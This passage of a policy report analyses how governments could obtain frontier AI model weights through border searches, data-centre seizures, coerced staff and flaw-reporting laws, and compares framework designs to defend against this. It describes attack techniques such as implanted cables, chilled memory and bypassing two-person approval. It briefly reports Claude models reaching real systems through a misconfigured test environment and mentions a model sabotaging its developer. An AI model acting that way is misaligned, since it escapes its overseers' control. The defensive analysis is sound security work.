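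The other case involves Carlos Gutierrez, then the US Secretary of Commerce. News outlets reported that someone was believed to have copied the contents of his laptop during an official visit to China in late 2007. This is weaker evidence because the copying was only suspected. If it did happen, it didn't require Gutierrez's cooperation, so rules about when a traveller may refuse would have been irrelevant.

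According to RAND, agents can copy an encrypted laptop's drive while its owner is out, record the password with a hidden camera in the hotel room, and decrypt the copy later. They can also leave behind a USB cable with a concealed chip, which costs about $180 and gives remote control of a computer. A laptop that officers return after an hour out of its owner's sight may therefore be more dangerous to the developer than one they keep, because the owner will connect it to the company's network.

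### What officers would find

A phone is unlikely to contain a frontier model. If a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up two bytes, the file size is:

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or two terabytes

Most phones hold only a fraction of that. But a model with 50 billion parameters would take up 100 gigabytes at the same precision and fit on many phones. Developers can shrink the file further by storing each number less precisely. Size therefore protects only the largest models, and only when people carry ordinary devices.

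Officers are more likely to find things that help them obtain the weights. The table applies to a developer that requires two people to approve any copy.

| Found on the device | Does it still lead to the weights? |
|---|---|
| Password or open session | Not alone, unless an emergency route avoids the second approval |
| Messages | Indirectly, by revealing who can approve a copy and how to deceive or threaten them |
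| Code | Indirectly, if it exposes a flaw in the storage or approval system |
| Research idea | No, but it could help train a rival model |
| A stray copy of the weights | Yes, immediately |

RAND notes that emergency routes are common in systems with multiparty authorization, and that companies tend to neglect them. If a developer normally requires two approvals but lets one engineer override them at night, anyone holding that engineer's laptop can get around the requirement alone.

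Stray copies are a known problem in other fields. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. The department's protections for its main database did not protect the copy.

A research idea may be the most valuable thing that officers can realistically take, because it can fit in a single message. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state that stole sixteen months' worth of ideas could train an equally good model with a quarter of the computing power. It would still need chips, data and people who understood the ideas.

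### Clean devices and suspended access

Companies can limit what border officers find on employees' devices. Steptoe recommends that employees travel with "clean" devices, which contain no sensitive information, and access the data they need remotely after they arrive. Hou and colleagues suggest signing out of online services and turning off automatic logins. Shutting a device down completely before the checkpoint also helps, because it returns the data to its encrypted state.

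This advice suits lawyers and executives better than people who can copy model weights. If people with that access log in remotely on arrival, most of the risk returns, because the host state's officers can reach them at a hotel as easily as at the airport. A developer could instead suspend these employees' access before they leave and restore it only when they return in person. If a colleague could restore access after a phone call, officers could force the traveller to make that call.

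If a company cancels a password before a trip, officers who obtain it gain nothing. If the company remotely wipes a laptop that officers are holding, it or the employee might face the same kind of charge as Turnick. Cancelling the password after a seizure is probably safer because it destroys nothing on the laptop, though a court might still ask why the company did it.

Some people should not travel to countries whose governments want the weights, and the few who can export weights have the strongest reason to stay away. The follow-up to RAND's framework includes travel restrictions at its top levels. Carrying a clean laptop doesn't protect what a traveller knows or prevent the government from imposing an exit ban. But travel restrictions also make it harder for researchers to learn from each other at conferences, and researchers may prefer an employer that lets them attend.

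Governments have begun to warn their citizens about these searches. In April 2026 China urged travellers to avoid Seattle's airport after the United States refused entry to 20 Chinese scholars. Steptoe's advice to Chinese companies is nearly the same as what an American developer might give staff going to Beijing.

### Soldiers in the data centre

Data centres can't be moved when the political situation changes. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held staff who resisted at gunpoint. In its account of the events, RAND does not mention any copying of data. The case is strong evidence that an army can take control of many sites within hours, but only weak evidence that it could then read encrypted files.

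The speed matters to AI developers because it leaves no time for the legal objections a company could raise if it received an order. A night-shift technician held at gunpoint can't call the company's lawyers, and he may know how to get into the servers.

RAND also raises the possibility of attacks by foreign armies if particular models become strategically important, and notes that a foreign military has already attacked a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. But the host state's police may need only a warrant and a vehicle to carry away the hardware.

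### Frontier models in host states

Developers that build AI data centres abroad, for example in the Gulf, gain access to land, electricity and investment. The risk to their weights depends first on what they run there. A site used to train a model or to answer users' questions with it has to hold the model's weights in usable form. If a developer uses the site only for smaller models, or for work such as preparing data, it would lose equipment in a seizure but not its best model.

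Soldiers would need to capture only enough of the site to get one complete copy of the model. If each AI chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, ten chips could hold a two-terabyte model, though in practice the developer would use more to leave room for users' conversations. A site with 100,000 such chips could contain thousands of complete copies.

Responsibility for the site may be split among several companies. A local firm might own the building, an American cloud provider might run the machines, and a security company might guard the gates. The developer might have no staff there. This can protect its employees from arrest, but the people who first meet the police then do not work for the developer and may lose their own licences if they resist. A contract can require them to report a search to the developer, unless local law forbids it.

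A host state can also secretly tamper with a data centre long before any open seizure. It can compel the local contractors who install the cables, maintain the cooling and clean the floors to help it. Attackers once posed as overnight janitors at a Japanese bank's London office to install keyloggers, which record what people type, on its computers. RAND concludes that an attacker with physical access to a machine can usually get at the information on it, even when the data is encrypted. Secret tampering would appeal to a government that wants both the weights and the data centre's future business.

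Before signing a lease, a developer would need to know who can authorise a search of the building, whether a judge must approve it, and whether emergency powers remove that requirement. A law that protects customers' personal data might not protect model weights, because they are the developer's own property. A law against unauthorised access might not help either, since it rarely binds officers with a valid warrant.

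A host state could fill some of these gaps by promising the developer's home state that it will not inspect or seize the servers. It would have good reason to keep that promise if it depended on the home state for new chips, because weights lose value as better models appear, while a steady supply of chips keeps its data centres useful for years. The promise would be less reliable in a crisis, when the supply might stop anyway.

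Such a promise also depends on who is in power. In Myanmar, an assurance from the overthrown government would have lapsed in practice just when a company needed it. The developer might also have no right to enforce the agreement, because it would be between two states, and the developer's home government could decide not to enforce it if a military base or an oil contract mattered more.

### What encryption and deletion can stop

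A developer can prepare for the seizure of a site in three main ways. It can encrypt the disks (encryption at rest). It can keep the keys in another country and release them only when a server starts up, after checking that nobody has altered the machine. Or it can set an alarm to trigger rapid deletion of the weights or the keys that decrypt them.

| What the host state does | Encryption at rest | Remote key release | Rapid deletion |
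|---|---|---|---|
| Carries off disks or switched-off servers | Works if the keys are elsewhere | Works: the developer refuses the next request | Adds little |
| Takes over running servers by surprise | Fails: the weights are already decrypted in memory | Fails for keys already released | Works if it finishes first |
| Tampers with machines over months | Weak: a device may capture the key in use | Works if the check detects the change | Fails until someone notices |
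| Orders the developer to hand over a copy | Fails: the developer can decrypt it | Fails: the developer can release the key | May be a crime |

If soldiers seizing a data centre cut the power, they would lose any model weights held in ordinary memory, which needs electricity to keep its contents. Skilled attackers would keep the servers running. They might also chill the memory chips with liquid nitrogen, which preserves the contents long enough to restart the machine with software that reads them. Memory encryption of the kind used in confidential computing makes this harder, as long as the chip that performs the encryption withstands the attack.

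Deletion has to be fast. Overwriting two terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes, and soldiers who controlled the machine could copy the weights at the same speed. Destroying the encryption key takes a fraction of a second and makes the encrypted files on the disks useless. The decrypted weights in memory would still need erasing, but each chip holds only part of them, and the chips can all erase their parts at once.

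If a false alarm led to the loss of this copy, the developer would still have another at home, and service would be interrupted only while it reloaded the file. It can therefore use a sensitive alarm, for example one that triggers when the site loses contact with headquarters for several minutes. The host state could then disrupt the service by cutting the connection, but it could already do so by cutting the electricity.

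The people at the site would bear a greater risk. If the weights are deleted as soldiers enter, the soldiers may blame the technician on site. Prosecutors could also accuse local staff of destroying evidence, even if a computer in another country triggered the deletion. Before loading any weights, a developer would need to check whether the host state's law allows automatic deletion, and tell that state's officials that nobody in the building can start or stop it.

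## Whether legal reach and hacking skill rise together

A single ranking of attackers is accurate only if the states with the most legal reach over a developer are usually also the best hackers. Some states can use their legal reach to improve their hacking, because a government that can give orders to software companies can learn about flaws for its hackers to exploit.

### How China's flaw-reporting rule works

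A software flaw is most useful to hackers before the software's maker releases a fix. In July 2021 three Chinese authorities issued a rule, effective that September, that gives the government early knowledge of many such flaws. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) explains that a company that makes hardware or software must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan.

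According to Duan and Xie's summary, the rule only encourages people other than the maker to report flaws, though news reports often describe the duty as binding anyone who finds one. But the rule also restricts researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, and from sending unpublished details abroad to anyone except the maker. A researcher who wants the flaw fixed will therefore usually tell the maker, which must then tell the ministry.

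Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American policy research organisation, traced where the information goes next:

1. The ministry stores the report in a database that it does not publish.
2. It shares the report with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's emergency response team for computer networks.
3. CNCERT/CC gives partner organisations access through a database of its own.
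4. Those partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of an American health insurer.

Cary and Del Rosso establish that intelligence officers have access to the reports, but only infer that hackers use them. They argue that organisations with hacking missions "would be negligent" if they ignored the reports. They also cite a 2022 Microsoft report that Chinese groups were using more zero-days (flaws for which no fix exists yet), probably because of the rule, but concede that less than a year of data is not enough to show a trend.

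The evidence is stronger for an older database, which the Ministry of State Security runs itself. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), in *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, found signs that the ministry affected what the database published. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the 2017 analysis showed that the ministry probably passed serious flaws to its hackers and delayed publishing them. The database's 151 partner companies must together supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. But these companies applied to become partners, so the figures do not measure what the two-day rule collects.

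Chinese hacking contests may also supply contractors with software flaws. Lawfare reports that, according to leaked files from the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon, its employees believed security agencies passed on flaws from one such contest for contractors to use. China's foreign ministry told Insurance Journal (2025) that the reporting rules are meant to prevent leaks. The rules may well have a defensive use too. Cary and Del Rosso think the new database probably helps Chinese security companies detect attacks.

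The rule could help China turn its legal reach over a software maker into an ability to hack an AI developer that does no business in China, because the developer may run that maker's software. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate that makers took nine days on average to fix a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. If a maker told the ministry on the second day, Chinese hackers could have up to a week to use the flaw against the developer.

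### What the SharePoint attacks showed

In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. They breached more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group probably based in China. It dates the first attempts to 7 July or earlier.

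Microsoft had described the flaws to partner security companies shortly before then, as Kaohoon International's *Microsoft Limits Chinese Access to Early Alert for Cybersecurity Breach* reported. These companies belong to a programme that warns them early so that they can protect their customers, and at least a dozen were Chinese. Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details, but its spokesperson would say only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

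| Claim about the SharePoint attacks | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Chinese state groups exploited the flaws | Microsoft observed them doing it |
| A partner company leaked the flaws | The timing, and suspected leaks in 2012 and 2021 |
| Chinese law or officials made the partner leak them | None specific to this case |

Even if a Chinese partner did leak the details, the two-day rule may not be the reason. Duan and Xie read that duty as falling on the product's maker, here Microsoft, and not on a security company that hears about the flaw. The partner could have acted under the broader National Intelligence Law, for money or through carelessness. Cary gave Claims Journal an explanation that depends less on law, saying that Chinese partners "have to respond to incentives from the government". The attacks are therefore weak evidence that legal compulsion contributed to Chinese hacking skill,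 though they are good evidence of the skill itself.

Without waiting for proof, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. It now sends these partners general information six hours before it releases its monthly fixes, while other partners can qualify for detailed guidance up to five days ahead. Microsoft also confirmed that it had closed the centres in China where officials could once inspect its source code.

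Microsoft's new limits on early warnings depend on the law that binds a partner, regardless of how skilled that country's hackers are. Microsoft is in effect treating a government's legal reach as a separate risk from its hacking skill, and supporters of measuring the two separately want AI developers to do the same.

### Comparing power at home with hacking abroad

*National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), from Harvard's Belfer Center, allows a rough test of whether legal reach and hacking skill rise together. It ranks 30 states on eight objectives. One is domestic surveillance, which includes giving officials legal permission to conduct it, and another is hacking foreign states for national security secrets.

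Some states rank very differently on the two objectives. Saudi Arabia ranks 5th for domestic surveillance and 20th for foreign intelligence, and Egypt ranks 6th and 29th. Britain shows the opposite pattern, ranking 29th and 3rd.

A rank correlation summarises the pattern across all 30 states. It is 1 if both lists have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the other upside down. With *d* for the difference between a state's two ranks, the squares of *d* add up to 3,106, and the correlation is:

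1 − (6 × 3,106) ÷ (30 × (30² − 1)) = 1 − 18,636 ÷ 26,970 = 0.31

States with more power over people at home tend to be somewhat better at hacking abroad, but there are many exceptions. Domestic surveillance is also a poor measure of a state's legal reach over an AI developer. Britain, for example, ranks low on domestic surveillance, yet its government could serve a secret notice on Apple.

The table below compares the index with the main ways each state could reach an American developer. The last column is an assessment based on the laws and cases described above, and it would vary with a developer's offices, servers, investors and staff.

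| State | Overall rank | Foreign intelligence rank | Main sources of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | The company itself, as its home state |
| China | 2 | 2 | Employees' relatives; any local staff |
| Russia | 3 | 10 | Employees' relatives; any local staff |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 3 | Services to British users; any local office |
| Iran | 10 | 18 | Employees' relatives |
| North Korea | 14 | 25 | Almost none |
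| Saudi Arabia | 21 | 20 | Any data centre there; any Saudi investment in the developer |
| United Arab Emirates | Not ranked | Not ranked | Any data centre there; any Emirati investment in the developer |

North Korea is the clearest example of a state with hacking skill but little reach over AI developers and their staff. It ranks first of the 30 states for making money through hacking, but American sanctions keep developers from opening offices there, and few of their engineers are likely to have close family in the country. Sanctions also keep American developers out of Iran, but an engineer with parents in Tehran could still be vulnerable to pressure through them.

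The Gulf states may be the clearest example of the opposite combination, if a developer runs its best model in one of their data centres. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research organisation, found that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used hacking for surveillance but had no world-class strengths in other areas, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*. IISS also described Singapore's cyber-intelligence capabilities as modest, and a developer could easily have a regional office there.

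The two Gulf states may be catching up in hacking skill. Lieber Institute's *Firewalls and Fault Lines* describes their cyber programmes as mature. Recorded Future's *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield* reports that a group linked to the United Arab Emirates used a zero-day against a Turkish defence organisation. IISS noted that both countries are rich enough to buy foreign cyber services. Wealth can therefore increase legal reach and hacking skill together, since a government can use the same oil revenue to hire hackers, build data centres and invest in AI companies.

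Poorer states cannot buy hacking skill so easily, but they may not need it. The soldiers who entered Myanmar's data centres in 2021 did not need zero-days because they had guns. Such states also could not easily copy China's reporting rule. China learns of so many software flaws through the rule because it has a large software industry and a market that foreign companies want to sell to.

### Why the index is only a rough guide

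No score in the index measures how well a state could steal model weights. The foreign intelligence objective excludes commercially sensitive information. Industrial espionage is instead part of the objective of growing a country's technology industry. That objective also covers legal activities, such as investment in research.

The scores also combine a state's capabilities with its apparent intent to use them. Vietnam's capability stayed about the same between 2020 and 2022, but its overall rank rose from 20th to 8th because its rank for intent rose from 16th to 3rd. Including intent makes sense for predicting which states will act, but a developer deciding how strong its defences should be also needs to know what a currently uninterested state could do if it changed its mind.

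Voo and colleagues used only public information, and warn that secretive states will rank too low. They suspect that China, Israel, Iran and North Korea in particular are ranked too low. They had to estimate the number of military cyber staff for nine of the 30 states, including North Korea and Saudi Arabia. They also say that they cannot use public data to measure how technically complex a known attack was.

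The index ranks Israel 19th overall, behind Spain and New Zealand. But IISS had placed Israel in its second tier, alongside China and Russia, according to National Technology's *UK ‘second tier’ cyberpower*.

These problems make the correlation of 0.31 too uncertain to rely on by itself. A better measure of hacking skill might raise or lower it. The example of North Korea is more reliable, because correcting its hacking score would not give it legal power over a company in California.

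### If AI makes hacking skill cheap

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals, so sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack. In one case, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so they don't show what most attackers achieve.

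AI complicates scales such as RAND's, which defines its levels partly by the number of people and the amount of money behind an operation. If ten people with AI can do what once took a hundred, a small state could run an OC4 operation without the budget that RAND associates with one, but AI cannot give that state a data centre on its territory or a police force with power over the developer's staff.

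Whether legal reach becomes more valuable depends on how well developers defend themselves. Take a state with a 25% chance of obtaining the weights by compulsion, like the second state in the earlier invented example, and again assume that compulsion and hacking are independent:

| Chance of success by hacking | Chance by either route | Added by compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 27.3% | 24.3 points |
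| 30% | 47.5% | 17.5 points |
| 90% | 92.5% | 2.5 points |

If AI helps attackers more than defenders, most states will be able to steal weights by hacking, and few will need to compel anyone to hand them over. If developers use AI to fix the flaws in their systems, hacking will rarely work, and states with legal reach over developers will have an advantage that most others lack. Leading developers are reportedly at about SL3, which suggests that easier hacking would help many states in the short term. A developer that later reached SL5 might be in more danger from its host states than from hackers.

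AI-assisted hacking can also help a state find people to threaten. Anthropic describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that compromised companies providing Wi-Fi to hotels. The group combined guests' details with data from their devices to choose whom to target next. Anthropic does not report that the group threatened anyone, but a state could use the same information to learn when an engineer is travelling and where they are staying.

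### Which states a single ranking misplaces

Among the largest powers, legal reach and hacking skill correlate strongly enough to make a single ranking useful. A developer that treats China as an OC5 attacker will not underestimate it, whether the threat comes from Chinese hackers or from officials who pressure an employee's family. The United States also belongs at the top on both measures, but an American developer cannot work out from that rank how to defend itself against its own government.

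A single ranking based mostly on hacking skill underrates host states with modest hackers. If a developer runs a frontier model in Saudi Arabia, for instance, the kingdom's 21st place doesn't reflect its police's ability to take the servers. The error is smaller for states with skilled hackers but no legal reach. North Korea should be ranked by its hackers' skill, but a developer that moved its servers or screened its staff's relatives because of North Korea would probably be wasting money.

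A higher correlation between legal reach and hacking skill across countries would not solve this problem for an individual developer, because each lease the developer signs can change a state's legal reach over it.

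## How weight security frameworks could deal with compelled and coerced access

A lease on a foreign data centre can give another government a way to take a developer's weights. A framework that covered compulsion would therefore require a security review before the developer signed the lease. Anthropic's published policy bases its security requirements on what its models can do, so a lease does not change those requirements.

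### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July pairs each dangerous capability with two sets of measures. The first is what Anthropic plans to do itself, and the second is what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the second set unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

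| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended protection against theft, industry-wide |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
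| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Experimental security projects, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, and enough to stop teams backed by top-tier states |

Anthropic mentions top-tier states only in the last row, and its recommendation there looks low by RAND's standards. Those states would probably make a model that can automate AI research a top priority, and RAND matches their top-priority operations to SL5.

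The last row may already apply. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it has. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

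Two of Anthropic's recommendations bear on compulsion, although neither mentions it. One is that a developer prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Those inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. A developer could therefore need different levels of security against two states with equally good hackers, because only one had accepted oversight. This distinguishes attackers by whether they accept oversight as well as by skill, but not by their power over the developer.

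The other recommendation is for controls on insiders. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic wants these controls to restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, so that none of them can bypass the rules on how staff use the models. If the chief executive also could not override the controls on the weights, an order to the chief executive would achieve much less. But Anthropic is worried about insiders who misuse a model for their own ends, and a company under orders might be able to remove the controls through its normal procedures.

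Anthropic's policy doesn't make clear whether it covers lawful demands. It refers to "theft" and "unauthorized access", and a copy that a company makes under a valid order is arguably neither. The policy contains no procedure for responding to government demands for weights. Anthropic says it handles some legal obligations in separate documents, so it may have an unpublished procedure.

### Why Anthropic excluded state-compromised insiders

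In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against "state-compromised insiders", a category that includes employees coerced by a state, or against any sophisticated insiders. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

It gave two reasons, one for each danger that ASL-3 was meant to address. The first danger was that many people would use a model without safeguards to make weapons. Anthropic thought a jailbreak that anyone could use to get past a model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. The second danger was that an AI system would sabotage the company from inside, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

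This reasoning is sound for those two dangers, but it leaves out how likely a state is to coerce an engineer and what that state would do with the model. A government that wanted the weights for its own weapons programme or AI research would not need to share them with thousands of amateurs. Anthropic's newer threshold for automated research covers this kind of thief, so the 2025 argument is a poor reason to keep the exclusion for models that reach that threshold.

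Some of Anthropic's controls should still hinder a coerced employee. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans to end permanent access to the weights. Employees would have to request temporary access, give a reason, confirm with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to set up decoys, including fake model weights, that raise an alarm when opened. A coerced engineer who knows which files are real would not open a decoy by mistake, but could open one deliberately to call for help.

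### The reported rating and Anthropic's objection

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, but Reuters could not verify the report (Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*). According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

The objection has some force, because an outsider can't see whether a company really requires two approvals for a copy, or how quickly its security team notices a strange login. But lack of access could make the rating too generous as easily as too harsh. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they did not fully meet even that level.

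Anthropic's own account is similar. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security among the measures that block a misbehaving model, so weight security concerns more than foreign spies. According to Faisal, Anthropic called its security inadequate in the report for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Sophisticated insiders remained out of scope, as did states that attack through chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer met the standard either.

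An assessor without internal access could make more progress on legal reach, because much of what determines it is public. The assessor would still need the company's help to learn where the people who can copy the weights live.

### A jurisdiction test for customers

Anthropic already considers which governments have power over its customers. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic's stated reason was that laws in such places can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services.

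This test does not depend on the customer's honesty or technical skill. It is also fairly easy to apply, because ownership records exist and the 50% threshold is clear. But the threshold is crude. A company with a 49% Chinese owner passes, and so does an American-owned company with a large office in Beijing, although China's intelligence law may bind that office.

A developer could ask the same question about the firms that hold its weights, but the test would have to start with where the servers and people are, and then add ownership. An American cloud provider with machines in the Gulf would pass a test of ownership alone, yet the local police can seize those machines as easily as a local firm's.

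### One developer under four governments

Suppose an American developer at SL3 has an office in London and rents a data centre in a Gulf state. Twenty employees can take part in copying the weights, sixteen in the United States and four in London, and any two of them can approve a copy. The Gulf site runs the developer's best model for users, so the servers there hold its weights in usable form. One of the sixteen employees in the United States has parents in a fourth country, which has no other connection to the company.

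Each government could get the weights in a different way. The American government can order the company to hand them over. British officials could compel two of the London employees if a British law turned out to cover weights. The Gulf state's police can seize running servers, and the fourth state can threaten the parents.

The table shows how five possible designs would affect these routes. The assessments assume that the developer carries out each design properly.

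| Design | American order | Two approvers in London | Gulf seizure | Threat to the parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, with SL4 as the target | Open | Open | Open | Harder |
| A reach rating for each state | Open | Closed if the developer acts on the rating | Closed if it acts | Unchanged |
| Conditions on location | Open | Closed | Closed | Unchanged |
| Compulsion declared out of scope | Open | Open | Open | Unchanged |
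| Protection by the home state | Open | Less likely | Less likely | Slightly less likely |

None of the five stops the American government. A company can slow an order from its home state and make it more visible, but the officials who would enforce the company's safeguards work for that same state.

### Keeping one ranking

Keeping RAND's levels and aiming for SL4 would require the fewest changes to the developer's written framework. The extra controls are burdensome, mainly because they slow down research, but the developer needs most of them to protect against hackers anyway.

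SL4 would make the employee whose parents are threatened less useful to the fourth state, because monitoring would be more likely to catch an unusual copy. It would help little in the London case, where two authorised people could still follow the normal procedure. In the Gulf case, stronger software defences would not keep police away from the machines, but memory encryption might still stop them from reading the weights.

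This design would be the easiest to audit, because the criteria are the same for every company. That uniformity is also a weakness, because the developer could pass an audit in January, move its best model to the Gulf in February and keep its certificate, as long as the new site had the same locks and software.

### Rating each state's reach

A second rating could record what each state can obtain without hacking. The scale could be short:

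| Rating | What officials can get through their power over people and property |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing known |
| 1 | Something useful, but not a complete copy |
| 2 | A complete copy, using people or equipment on their territory |
| 3 | A complete copy, by ordering the company itself to make it |

The United States would get a 3. Britain and the Gulf state would each get a 2, and the fourth state a 1. RAND's operational capacities would still describe how well each state can hack.

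The developer could easily lower the British rating. Twenty people form 190 possible pairs of approvers, and only six of those pairs consist of two people in London. Requiring at least one approver in the United States would rule out only those six pairs and lower Britain's rating to 1. A Londoner under orders could still try to deceive an American colleague into approving a copy.

The developer could lower the Gulf state's rating only by moving its best model, which the rating does not require. Executives could decide that the site's income is worth the risk, but they would have to do so knowingly, and a board or an insurer could ask them to justify the decision.

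The main running cost is legal advice. Lawyers have to review each host state's laws on search, seizure and emergency powers, and do so again whenever the developer signs a lease, takes on a large investor or gives another employee the power to approve copies. For a company with three or four countries to consider, this would be a small part of the security budget.

An outside auditor could check the ratings by comparing the company's list of sites and approvers with its leases, payroll and access records. Two auditors could also rate the same company separately, and if they often disagreed, the definitions would need revising. Auditors could do little to check information about employees' relatives.

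This scale is also flawed because it combines legal orders with armed force, even though a company can contest only the orders in court. A developer choosing between legal defenses and physical security would need to know which of the two threats a score of 2 represents.

### Conditions on where weights, keys and people may be

Pass-or-fail conditions would take the decision away from the executives. A demanding version could have four:

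1. No host state has the best model's weights on its territory in usable form.
2. No host state has enough approvers or key holders on its territory to complete a copy.
3. Anyone who can approve a copy loses that power before travelling abroad, and gets it back only in person.
4. The same conditions apply to cloud providers, contractors and outside evaluators.

The hypothetical developer fails the first two. It can meet the second by adopting the rule about American approvers. Meeting the first would require bigger changes, though perhaps smaller than they seem, because the developer can swap work between sites instead of abandoning the Gulf.

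Suppose the Gulf site provides 30% of the developer's computing power, and the best model uses 50% of the total. The American sites, with the other 70%, can run all of the best model and still have 20% left for smaller models. The rest of the smaller models can run at the Gulf site. The developer pays for the move, users in the region get slightly slower answers, and the developer may lose customers who insist that their data stay in the country. If demand for the best model grew to 80% of the total, the American sites would no longer have room for it, and the developer would have to build more at home or turn users away.

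A looser first condition could allow usable weights in a host state whose police need a judge's approval to seize a server. That would suit a developer with data centres in a close ally. It would not have helped anyone in Myanmar in 2021, when soldiers acted without a judge's approval.

Strict conditions also favour developers from large countries. A company based in a small state may have no domestic site with enough electricity to run a frontier model, so the first condition would either exclude it from the market or make it move its headquarters to another state, which would then have full power over it.

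Outside firms need their own condition because a developer's rules can fail on machines it doesn't run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how a misconfiguration in a third-party testing environment gave Claude models access to the internet, and they got into real computer systems. Nobody stole any weights in that incident.

An auditor can check some chip locations by timing replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the auditor's computer sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it within five milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. Repeating the test for every chip that has permission to decrypt the weights would show that none of them is in the Gulf, although someone could still have saved a decrypted copy elsewhere.

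Anthropic already requires the executive responsible for its scaling policy to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. If the policy set conditions on location, this review could stop a lease that violated them before anyone signed it.

### Declaring compulsion out of scope

A developer could instead announce that its security rating covers theft but not government demands. Anthropic did something similar when it excluded state-compromised insiders. The announcement would take little effort and would not change any of the four routes, but customers and legislators would stop reading "SL4" as a promise that no government can get the weights.

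The wording matters because a developer that excluded all legal demands would be announcing that it had no plan for an order from the Gulf state. It could instead exclude only valid orders from its home state and treat all others as attacks. It could also commit to asking a court for a delay before it copies anything, and to telling the public as soon as the law allows.

One argument against saying even this much is that, by Schelling's reasoning about threats, a company that announces it will comply gives officials more reason to ask. The effect on a home state is probably small, since American officials already know that American companies obey court orders, but the effect on a host state could be large.

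An auditor would mostly check the company's honesty, including whether the exclusion appears wherever the company advertises its rating, whether it has a written procedure for demands, and whether staff at the Gulf site know whom to call. A rehearsal would test the procedure better than a document review. For example, the auditor could send the London office a mock order and see whether anyone copies a file before a lawyer has read the order.

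### Relying on the home state

The last design relies on the developer's own government to deal with foreign governments. American agencies could help vet the twenty approvers and warn the company if a foreign service had detained an approver's parents. Diplomats could get the Gulf state to promise that its police would leave the servers alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The head of Strider, which tracks state espionage, told reporters that foreign states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Former intelligence officers know how spy recruiters find and pressure people, which few security engineers do. But they can't protect employees' parents abroad, and they no longer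 have the powers of the agencies they left.

This design costs the developer little money but greatly reduces its independence. The developer would gain protection against three governments by making it easier for the fourth to take the weights.

Some former officials want the government to go further. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more about security and that someone should require them to. Legal requirements would strengthen the companies' own defences against any government, but they wouldn't protect weights from police in the Gulf unless they included conditions on where the weights could be held.

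This is also the hardest design to audit. An ordinary auditor could confirm that an agreement with the Gulf state exists but might not have clearance to read it. Nobody can test in advance whether the American government would enforce it during a crisis. The auditor could at least ask whether anything else would protect the weights if the agreement failed, and mark the site as unprotected if not.

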